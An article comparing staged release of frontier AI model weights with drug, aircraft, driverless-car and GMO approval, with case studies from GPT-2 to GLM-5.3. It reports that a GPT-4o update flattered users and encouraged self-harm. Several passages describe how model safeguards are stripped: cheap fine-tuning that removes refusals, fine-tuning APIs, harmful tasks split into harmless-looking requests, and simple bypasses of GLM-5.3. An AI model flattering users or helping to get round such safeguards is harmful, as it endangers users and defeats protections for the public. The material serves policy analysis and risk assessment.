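# Staged and gated release of frontier AI model weights compared with product approval

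## What it means to release model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Anyone who has the file containing them and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. Some developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, keep the file private and sell use of the model over the internet. Others publish it for anyone to download. Staged release falls between these. The developer widens access in planned steps, perhaps from a few outside testers to the users of an online service, and publishes the weights last or not at all. Any step can be gated, meaning open only to people or organisations that meet stated conditions. Medicines, aircraft, driverless cars and genetically modified organisms also reach the public in steps, but a regulator typically has to accept the test evidence before the product goes on sale,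 whereas a developer releasing weights in stages normally judges its own evidence.

### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model produces text by turning words into numbers, putting those numbers through a very long series of calculations, and working out which word is likely to come next. The weights are the numbers in those calculations that are set during training, when a computer adjusts them little by little over an enormous body of text. The finished weights capture what the model has learned (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, but copying the resulting file costs almost nothing. The largest models need far more computing power to run than a household computer has, so *Beyond Release*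 (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) treats the hardware to serve a model as a separate condition of access.

A model whose weights anyone may download is an open-weight model. People often call such models open-source, usually wrongly. Open-source software comes with its full code, under a licence that leaves others largely free to use and change it. Meta's Llama models come with weights and the code to run them, but without the training code, and under a licence that restricts their use. Licence terms are a weak control. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly forbids.

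Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It changes the weights slightly but can change the behaviour a great deal. Developers use it to make a raw model answer helpfully and refuse dangerous requests, mostly by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. Someone else can fine-tune the same model for medical notes, legal drafting or a language with few speakers. Fine-tuning works equally well for removing the developer's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites one team that undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing, and another that needed only about a hundred examples. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals accidentally.

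Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. Some are built into the weights through refusal training, through filtering the training data so that the model doesn't learn things like the details of dangerous pathogens, and through "unlearning", a kind of fine-tuning that suppresses knowledge the model already has. Anyone who downloads the weights gets these safeguards with them. A host adds others on its own computers, including filters that screen requests and answers, software that monitors accounts for signs of abuse, identity checks, and staff who can close an account. These are not part of the weights file. A developer may publish its filters alongside the weights, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) says this can be very valuable, but anyone who runs the model can leave the filters off.

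Once the weights are public, a developer can count only on the safeguards inside them. Fine-tuning can quickly remove refusals, but filtering hazardous material out of the training data can hold up better, because fine-tuning then has less knowledge to restore. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering out text on biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning that material than defences added after the main training. However, Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models from OpenAI. A filtered model can also still use the missing information if a user supplies it, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint guide from the Chinese safety organisation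 Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai.

### From internal use to open download

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Five positions on that scale matter for weights, and they differ in what the developer can still see, change and withdraw.

| Form of access | What outsiders get | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
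|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | All use, if it keeps records | Everything | Everything |
| Vetted testers, on the developer's computers | Requests and answers, or deeper inspection | The testers' activity and their findings | The model and its safeguards | The testers' access |
| Hosted access | Use through an application or a programming interface | Requests, answers and accounts, but little of what customers do with the answers | The model, filters and limits, for all users at once | One account, one feature or the whole model |
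| Controlled download | The file, after approval | Who received the file from the developer | Later versions only | Future downloads, but no existing copy |
| Open download | The file | Download counts and variants that people post publicly | Later versions only | Its own download page, but no existing copy |

Vetted testers get different levels of access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) separates three. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals and more documentation. White-box access opens the weights and internal workings. The paper suggests that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, and grey-box access for a significant jump in capability. White-box testing does not require the developer to hand over the weights file, since the tester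 can work on the developer's machines. If the developer does send out a copy, that is a controlled download, even if the contract calls it something else.

Hosted access ranges from a chat application to an API, an interface through which other programs send requests. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. A host can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. Toh and Jain observe that it loses all of these powers over any downloaded copy. For example, after an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI, which hosted the model, restored the previous version.

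Hosting does not make a model secure. Researchers have removed a closed model's safeguards through its fine-tuning API, and a user can split a harmful task into requests that each look harmless. But the host has records of how the model was used and can close the account when it notices misuse.

Controlled download is technically much closer to publication than to hosting. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, an author can require users to request access to a model, which is then called a "gated model". The gate controls who can download the file from that page, but not what happens to the copy afterwards. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, for research only, not for public or commercial use, and approved applicants case by case. CyberScoop reported that a download link appeared on the forum 4chan soon afterwards and that copies spread through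 file-sharing networks. Fortune (2023) noted that anyone could then download the model, tamper with it and deploy it as they wished. Solaiman had warned that same February that gating a downloadable model is technically unreliable because researchers share files within their circles, but acknowledged that it still creates some barrier.

Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, places the critical point on the scale where weights become publicly available. The LLaMA leak is a reason to place it one step earlier, where the first copy leaves the developer's computers, because from then on the developer depends on every recipient's honesty and security.

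### Why publication is one-way

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but cannot undo the release. Tse and colleagues regard this asymmetry as one of the defining features of open-weight risk management. It exists because people can easily make exact copies of the weights, which the developer cannot delete. The larger gpt-oss model, which OpenAI published in August 2025, was drawing over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote about it. If the site deleted the model, people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still considers takedowns a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a motivated person can look for a copy elsewhere.

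Releasing a corrected version of a model's weights does not replace the faulty one. A host can fix its model for every user at once, but people with their own copy must choose to install the update, and someone who wants the flaw will keep the old file.

A developer who is unsure about releasing a model's weights therefore has a reason to offer hosted access first, because it can still publish the weights later but can't take them back once published. Z.ai did this with its GLM-5.3 model, giving it to vetted security partners, then offering hosted access, and then publishing the weights. In the meantime, people who need the weights have to go without them. Waiting also keeps the choice open only if the weights don't leak. In 2022, Stability AI offered hosted access to Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and planned to release the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later, according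 to Solaiman.

### What open weights offer and what they risk

Zhang, drawing on earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists five properties that set open-weight models apart: broader access, greater customisability, local adaptation and use, and the developer's inability to rescind access or monitor use. Advocates of openness tend to cite the first three and critics the last two, but all five follow from users having their own copy of the weights. A hospital can run the model on its own machines to keep patient records from outside companies, and a criminal can run it the same way without any outside company seeing what they do.

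Independent scrutiny is the benefit that bears most directly on safety. Outsiders can check a developer's claims against the model itself, and some research into how models work internally needs the weights, which hosted access does not usually provide. When the Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, independent safety researchers could study a system close to the frontier. When more people examine a model, it is more likely, though not certain, that someone will find a flaw. Outsiders cannot repeat the training with the weights alone, because they would also need the data and code.

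Openness also lets people run a model without an internet connection or adapt it to a language that large firms neglect, and it lets smaller firms compete without paying to train their own. Nobody seems to have measured the monetary value of these benefits well. Özcan and colleagues rely on an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, but that figure is for software in general and is a poor guide to AI models.

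Releasing weights also carries risks, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot monitor use or recall the model. Some of the harm has already happened. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues knew of no widespread case of catastrophic misuse, but they warned against taking that as evidence of safety.

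Skill and hardware limit who can alter the largest models, but one competent team can remove a model's safeguards and post the result for anyone with the means to run it to download. The danger also grows with the models' capabilities, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Any single release should be judged by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools.

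### What an approval regime is

A drug maker needs a regulator's permission to release a new drug. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation in terms that apply well beyond drugs, though they doubt that the methods of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit frontier AI without changes. Under their definition, the regulator requires a firm to run tests before it takes some further step, such as putting a product on sale, and uses the test data to decide whether the firm may take that step.

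Testing and approval strengthen each other. A firm follows the regulator's testing rules because it can't sell its product without acceptable results. It also tests more than it would by choice, since the regulator is likely to set a higher bar for launch than the firm would. Most of the cost comes from this testing, and little from the agency's decision. A firm with more products on the way also has a reason to behave well, because it will need the same regulator's consent again.

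Some other kinds of rule resemble product approval but don't make permission depend on the results of experiments. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023) defines disclosure as a duty to share information about a system with the public, and registration as a duty to give information to a government regulator, sometimes with a ban on using unregistered models. Neither requires the developer to persuade an official that the product is safe enough. California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting, is an example of disclosure. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 went further by requiring developers of certain models to report test results to the government, but it gave the government no veto based on those results. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

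Approval is a form of licensing. A licensing rule forbids an activity without government permission, but that permission may depend on the applicant's competence, as it does for drivers, and require no experiment on a product. Under a liability rule, a firm can sell without anyone's consent but must pay if a court later holds it responsible for harm. These rules can operate together, as they do in medicine.

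Drug regulators keep some control after approving a drug. They can require new warnings, order further trials and take the drug off the market, which is why Carpenter and Ezell describe an approval as reversible "at least in fact". A licence to publish model weights would not be reversible in that sense, because copies of the weights would still exist after a regulator revoked it.

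## How drugs, aircraft, driverless cars and modified organisms are approved

The approval regimes for drugs, aircraft, driverless cars and genetically modified organisms all start with small, closely supervised tests and allow larger ones if the results are good. They differ mainly in the evidence regulators accept, because rare side effects, failing flight controls and invasive plants require different tests.

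### Drugs in the United States

A drug maker first tests a compound in the laboratory and on animals. It sends the results to the FDA with a plan for human trials, and the agency has 30 days to review them before the trials begin. *Step 3* of the FDA's guide to drug development gives typical figures for the three phases of these trials.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
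|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 healthy volunteers or patients | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the short-term side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Learn more about side effects and look for early signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Show whether the drug works and find less common side effects | 25% to 30% |

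Multiplying these shares implies that only 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. Companies abandon most of the others because of poor results or for commercial reasons, without asking for approval.

Drug trials get larger from phase to phase partly because small trials miss rare harms. If a side effect affects a proportion *p* of patients, the chance that none of *n* patients has it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if 60 people take a drug in Phase 1 and none has a certain reaction, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 20 people. If none of 3,000 people has it, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. Rarer side effects may be noticed only after the drug is on sale.

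This approach works because drug regulators know roughly what to look for. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the number of things that could go wrong with a drug is usually manageable, and that researchers have established ways to measure common dangers, such as liver damage, and estimate how likely they are.

Congress set the legal standard for drugs in two steps. Javorsky recounts in *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* how a badly prepared antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed over 100 Americans in 1937. The next year, Congress gave the FDA power to review drugs before sale. In 1960 the agency received an application for thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in dozens of countries. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer in her first month there, turned it down because the company had not supplied adequate evidence of safety, and she did not have to prove that the drug was harmful.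 By 1961 there were reports from Europe of severe birth defects in the children of women who had taken it. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

To get FDA approval, a company has to show that its drug is safe for the use on its label and provide "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it is effective. Nearly every drug has side effects, so in practice the FDA judges whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it. In its guide, the agency tells developers to have data from two large controlled trials before they apply, though since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

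The FDA's review of a drug is short compared with the trials. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the agency aims to decide within ten months of accepting the application, or six months if the drug has priority. The agency takes 60 days to accept an application, so a company normally waits about a year, or eight months with priority.

The company cannot sell the drug during that time. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), the FDA's ability to act drops significantly once a product is on sale. Doctors and insurers are a further check, because they can refuse to recommend or pay for a drug they think doesn't help.

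### Aircraft in the United States

An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of a design. The maker and the FAA first agree on which rules apply and how the maker will show that the design meets each one. If the existing rules do not cover a novel feature of the design, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

The manufacturer then does calculations, laboratory tests on parts and ground tests on larger structures. It flies prototypes under experimental certificates, which do not allow paying passengers. Once the company's own flights have gone well enough, FAA pilots take part in the official tests. An aircraft with a type of turbine engine that no certified aircraft has used before must also fly at least 300 hours to show that it works reliably in ordinary operation. For most other aircraft, the minimum is 150 hours.

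The type certificate covers only the design. The FAA separately approves the manufacturer's production system, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Certifying a new airliner typically takes five to nine years. The FAA issues the certificate itself, but it authorises some of the manufacturer's own engineers to check compliance on its behalf.

Airliner rules require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic failure is one likely to destroy the aircraft and kill most of the people aboard. Under American and European guidance, "extremely improbable" means about one occurrence per billion flight hours. This limit applies to each type of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft. The rules also require that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure, however unlikely the fault is.

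Regulators derived the number from the accident record. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these came from failures in aircraft systems. This gave a budget of one accident per ten million hours for all systems together. Assuming that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, regulators divided the budget equally among them:

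(1/1,000,000) × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour.

Nobody can confirm such a low rate by flying prototypes. By the same arithmetic as in drug trials, 95% confidence would require about 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many hours.

Engineers therefore estimate how often each component fails and identify which combinations of failures would be catastrophic. If an aircraft can fly on either of two systems, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing in a given hour, the chance that both fail in that hour is 1 in 10 billion. This holds only if the failures are independent. A shared power supply or the same maintenance mistake could disable both systems at once, so engineers have to look for such common causes too.

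Software doesn't wear out like a pump, and regulators don't try to assign numerical probabilities to its errors. They require stricter development and checking where an error would have worse consequences. The numerical method also suits model weights badly, because nobody has a table of failure rates for the parts of a language model. The method assumes that components fail by accident, whereas someone who downloads a model may deliberately look for a way to make it dangerous.

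### Driverless cars in California

California issues separate permits for testing driverless cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them to the public. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles updated the system in April 2026. Its announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), describes minimum test mileages for each phase and a new route to approval for heavy trucks.

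A manufacturer first tests the car away from public roads, under conditions that simulate where it will operate. A light vehicle must then cover at least 50,000 miles in self-driving mode on public roads, with a safety driver in the driver's seat. Those miles must span the car's "operational design domain", the conditions it is designed to handle, such as certain areas, road types, speeds and weather. The manufacturer can then apply to test with the seat empty, for at least another 50,000 miles, before it applies for deployment. Heavy trucks need 500,000 miles in each phase, up to 400,000 of which can be in other states.

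The California DMV does not let manufacturers charge the public for rides in test vehicles, so a company can't run a commercial service and call it a test. AI developers, by contrast, can sell access to a model they label a preview.

At every phase, the manufacturer must also submit a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the proposed use. It covers hardware and software failures, the safety of the AI, cybersecurity and how the company runs its fleet. The DMV can bring in outside experts to examine it.

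The test miles alone provide little evidence about rare, serious crashes. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles of driving, so a driverless car exactly as dangerous as the average vehicle would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal crash during its required 100,000 miles. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) puts all companies' test driving at more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, and the chance over that distance would still be only about 1 in 10. The mileage requirement can expose a car that is clearly unready, but evidence that the car rarely kills people has to come mostly from other sources, including the safety case and records of minor collisions, hard braking and system failures.

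The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* bars manufacturers from deploying an autonomous car until the department approves their application. The department must approve a complete application if testing satisfies it that the driving system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the regulations do not define "unreasonable risk" and give the department substantial discretion. If the car needs no driver, the department must also give public notice and wait 30 days before approving the application.

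A permit covers only the conditions the department has approved. Mercedes-Benz, for example, can deploy its system on certain highways, in daytime and at up to 40 miles per hour. A manufacturer must apply again to operate in a new area, add a vehicle model, change the operating hours or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For a light vehicle, the new application normally requires at least another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. Software updates are not on the list of changes that need a new application, unless they alter one of the listed conditions.

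In late October 2026, the California DMV listed 26 companies with permits to test self-driving cars with a safety driver. In early November, it listed six that could test them without one and four that could deploy them. The success rate can't be calculated from these figures, because some of the 26 companies may be at an early stage or have no plans to remove the driver.

A company that wants to charge for rides also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. On 21 November 2025 the DMV allowed Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, to expand into more of Northern and Southern California and use a new vehicle called the Ojai. Waymo applied to the commission in January 2026 and received its approval on 14 August, almost nine months after the DMV's (California Public Utilities Commission, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026).

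San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled Waymo cars could block trolley tracks, that the service would harm the taxi industry, and that local governments should have a say. The commission's staff rejected the protest because they could decide only whether Waymo's updated passenger safety plan met the existing requirements. Road safety was the DMV's responsibility, and the wider policy questions belonged in a separate rulemaking. Even with two regulators, then, an approval decision may not address some public objections.

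Waymo has expanded its paid service in stages. The commission's first approval, in August 2023, covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. Approval for parts of the Los Angeles area followed in March 2024 and for San José in May 2025. If something goes wrong, the DMV can shrink the fleet, shorten its hours, put safety drivers back in the cars or suspend the permit, and it can act immediately if a hazard is imminent. Waymo can carry out these orders because it still operates the cars, much as the host of an AI model controls the computers that run it.

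### Modified organisms in the European Union

Modified plants can reproduce and spread beyond their field. Directive 2001/18/EC, the main EU law on releasing genetically modified organisms, states that living organisms may cross national borders and that their effects on the environment "may be irreversible". It therefore requires much of the checking to take place before an organism leaves containment, and again before it reaches the market.

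The directive is based on a step-by-step principle. A developer may gradually reduce an organism's containment and increase the scale of its release, but only if an evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that the next one can go ahead. A new crop would typically start in a laboratory and a closed greenhouse, then move to a small field plot far from related plants. If the results are good, the developer can apply for larger trials at more sites, and eventually for permission to sell the seed.

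Before a field trial, the developer must send the national authority an assessment of the risks to human health and the environment. For a crop, the assessment covers whether the plant could become invasive, pass its new genes to wild relatives or harm other species, such as useful insects. The authority has 90 days to respond, not counting time waiting for further information from the developer. The trial cannot start without the authority's written consent, and the developer must report the results afterwards.

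The developer needs a separate consent to sell the organism, and must first have tested it satisfactorily in the field, in the kinds of ecosystem that its use could affect. One country's authority assesses the application, and the European Commission and the other member states can object. If they cannot settle an objection, the decision moves to the EU level.

Genetically modified crops for food or animal feed usually go through a related procedure. The European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks and aims to finish within six months, not counting time spent waiting for more data. The European Commission then proposes a decision, and the member states vote on it. The process often takes years. An authorisation lasts up to ten years before it needs renewal, and its holder has to monitor the product for unexpected effects.

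Few crops have reached European fields this way. For years, MON 810, an insect-resistant maize, has been the only modified crop that EU farmers could grow, and many member states have banned even that. In December 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to exempt some gene-edited plants from most of these requirements, if their genetic changes could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding.

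Of the four approval regimes, the one for modified organisms is closest to staged weight release, because organisms can reproduce and weights can be copied outside the developer's control. Containment can fail even in the early steps. In the early 2000s, a herbicide-resistant grass escaped from field trials held under American rules in Oregon, and it was still growing wild there years later. The LLaMA leak was a similar failure to contain model weights.

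Modified organisms differ from model weights in ways that matter for the final steps. A plant spreads only as fast as its pollen and seeds, far more slowly than a weights file, and an escaped population may die out. A small field trial can also show how a plant behaves outdoors before farmers grow it widely, but a small download trial shows little about what the public will do with a model, because its recipients are vetted researchers. Most of the useful evidence about weights therefore has to come from steps before the file leaves the developer's computers.

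### The four regimes and staged weight release

The AI Now Institute observed in 2024 that AI companies faced no gate to the market equivalent to the FDA's. A developer can therefore decide to publish a model even when the evidence about it is inadequate. Thalidomide, by contrast, stayed off the American market when Kelsey found the evidence on it inadequate.

| | US drugs | US aircraft | California driverless cars | EU modified organisms | Staged weight release |
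|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal default** | No sale without approval | No passenger service without certification | No testing or deployment on public roads without a permit | No field trial or sale without consent | Publication usually needs no prior approval |
| **Burden of proof** | The company must show safety and benefit | The manufacturer must show that the design meets the rules | The manufacturer must satisfy the DMV that there is no unreasonable risk | The developer must provide evidence of safety for health and the environment | The developer usually has to satisfy only its own standard |
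| **What is tested** | Effects on animals, then on people | Parts, systems and prototypes, alongside calculations of failure rates | The car under controlled conditions, then on public roads | The organism in containment, then in the field | Whatever capabilities and safeguards the developer chooses to test |
| **Who decides** | The FDA | The FAA | The DMV, plus the Public Utilities Commission for paid rides | National authorities for trials; national or EU authorities for sale | The developer |
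| **Can release be reversed?** | Sales can stop, but harm to patients may remain | The FAA can ground the aircraft | The DMV can restrict or suspend the fleet | Sales can stop, but the organism may persist in the wild | Hosted access can end, but copies of published weights remain |

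## Dividing a weight release into stages

The FDA tells a drug company what it has to show before each phase of its trials, but a developer that plans to publish a model's weights usually has to define the phases itself and can change them partway through.

### Choosing the stages

It makes sense to plan backwards from publishing the weights, the one step the developer can't undo. The developer lists what it needs to know before anyone can copy and alter the model, then assigns each question to the earliest stage that could answer it. Before each stage begins, it should write down which results would stop it from going on to the next, because by the end of the stage it may have announced a release date and promised the weights to customers, and it will be tempted to treat a bad result as good enough.

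For a model that is good at hacking, a plan could look like this:

| Stage | What to learn | What sets the length | What would stop the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing | What the model can do with its safeguards removed | Time to modify the model and run the tests | A dangerous ability well beyond that of existing open-weight models |
| Vetted testers | What the developer's own staff missed | Time for outsiders to test, report and check the fixes | A serious finding without a fix, or testers who lacked time or access |
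| Hosted access for defenders | Which software flaws the model can find | Time for software makers to repair them | Serious flaws in widely used software that still have no repair |
| Hosted access for everyone | How ordinary customers use and misuse the model | Enough monitored use to show the common kinds of abuse | Abuse that only the host's filters and account checks hold back |
| Open download | How people use and alter the model, as far as they make it public | No end | Nothing, because copies are already out |

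Evidence from the hosted stages applies only partly to a downloadable model, because the download doesn't include the host's filters. If those filters blocked a thousand dangerous requests, the hosted stage went well, but the developer has also learned that people or programs make such requests, which the host's filters could not block on a downloaded copy.

A developer can learn little about rare misuse from a hosted stage without incidents. By the same arithmetic as in drug trials, if none of 30,000 customers attempts something seriously harmful, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 customers would. Popular open-weight models are downloaded hundreds of thousands of times a month, so even that rate could mean dozens of dangerous users. The true number may be higher, because criminals have good reason to avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights.

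Approval regimes often measure a stage by the evidence it produces, as California does with its test mileages. A developer can similarly keep a stage open until testers have finished and the developer has fixed and retested the problems they found. A calendar date then works better as the earliest a stage can end than as a deadline. A model that adds little to what existing open-weight models can do may need less time.

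### GPT-2 in 2019

Staged release once meant publishing smaller versions of a model before larger ones. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in four sizes and published only the smallest. OpenAI feared that people would use the largest to write fake news, impersonate others online or automate spam. The sizes below are parameter counts, which roughly equal the number of weights.

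| Date in 2019 | Version published | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper describing all four versions |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, for research on bias and on detecting machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the staged release |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report |

OpenAI shared the larger versions privately with several research groups during those nine months. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. A team at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their cause. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered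 too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI also reported finding no strong evidence of misuse.

The Cornell scores were probably the most useful result, because they suggested that the full model's fake text would be only slightly more convincing than the previous release's. But the scores came from private access to the full model, so OpenAI could have collected them without publishing any of the smaller versions. The lack of visible misuse was weaker evidence, because it concerned smaller models that had been public for only a few months, and because machine-written text is hard to identify.

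OpenAI also had less control over the timetable than it appeared to have. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, two computer science graduates from Brown University trained and published their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

### OpenAI in 2025 and Moonshot in 2026

OpenAI did not publish the weights of another general language model until gpt-oss. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release, saying the researchers had done something unexpected and needed more time. On 11 July, a week before the rescheduled launch, he postponed it again for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, without setting a new date. He noted that the company could not take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI published them on 5 August, after reporting that even versions it had deliberately trained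 to be dangerous stayed below its own risk threshold.

The public could not use gpt-oss during the delay, so OpenAI could not learn from ordinary customers and had to rely on evidence from its staff and the outside experts they consulted. However, OpenAI earned nothing from the model while it waited, and with no new release date, it could in principle keep testing for as long as the tests required.

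The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in stages, selling hosted access first and publishing the weights on a schedule. It unveiled the model on 16 July 2026. Gordon (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*, reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model of that strength until early 2027. According to Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, Moonshot published the weights 11 days later, on 27 July, as it had promised earlier in the month. The file was 1.56 terabytes, too big for most home computers, but seven companies were already offering the model on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, most of them at the same price as Moonshot.

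### GLM-5.3, August 2026

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks. The Standard's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Wagner is not an entirely detached observer, because Concordia AI co-wrote its guide to open-weight risk management with Z.ai.

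The delay was due to the model's hacking ability. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that this ability had developed faster than the company expected during post-training, the training that follows a model's main training run. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in software, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2, its predecessor from June. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, scored 78.0% on ExploitBench.

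This was partly deliberate. Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the surprise was that the model's ability to attack the flaws improved more than the company had intended. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share the same base model, so size, which OpenAI had used to order its GPT-2 releases, could not show which was more dangerous.

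Z.ai opened GLM-5.3 in tiers:

- Selected security partners would "first evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings", in the words of an announcement that Knight (2026), in *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*, quotes.
- Customers could use the model through Z.ai's API, its coding subscription and its programming tool, ZCode, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Knight, by contrast, described the release on 18 August as limited to trusted partners.
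- The most sensitive hacking functions were for selected partners and verified users only, under a "trusted access" programme that KrASIA describes.
- Anyone could download the weights at the end of the delay.

The "trusted access" tier works only on a hosted service, and Axios reported that Z.ai admitted it could not control how people modified or used the published model. To keep the restriction in force, Z.ai would have had to remove the hacking abilities from the public version. Its model card mentions no such removal and lists the same high hacking scores.

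Z.ai held the weights for between 11 and 15 days, depending on which reported release date is correct. *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian technology company noze, gives 25 August, three days ahead of schedule, while other accounts give 28 or 29 August. The model card on Hugging Face has no publication date, and the page's creation date would not settle the matter because a developer can set up a page privately before opening it. noze also describes three days of activity by other developers as of 2 September, which fits the later dates better.

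Little is known about what the partners found in that time. The model card contains no results from their tests and lists no changes that resulted from them. One early tester, Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, wrote publicly that Vercel's engineers had used GLM-5.3 to scan sites for bugs and that he expected the model's low cost to help defenders. He did not report on its safeguards.

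At the launch, Z.ai described those safeguards as systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, along with training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. Some people who downloaded GLM-5.3 complained that it refused more often than GLM-5.2, so the training may have had some effect. But Z.ai could have done it before the delay began.

Outside testers later found the safeguards weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for the competitor Anthropic, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded versions of Anthropic's Claude. The security firm Irregular reported similar results. In its simulated attacks, GLM-5.3 did not refuse any offensive task and completed three of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least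 once, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

Z.ai could have tried simple bypass techniques within two weeks. If it did, it still released the weights after seeing the results. Better refusals would have given limited protection, because fine-tuning can remove them. A stronger stop condition would have been to withhold the weights if the model, with its refusals removed, let people do much more than they already could with Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2.

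Other critics objected to publishing such a model at all. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to Z.ai's launch page. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that such warnings may be overstated, citing a joint UK and US test in which Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious type of attack. But Kimi K3 scored only 32.2% on ExploitBench, so its failures give little reassurance about GLM-5.3.

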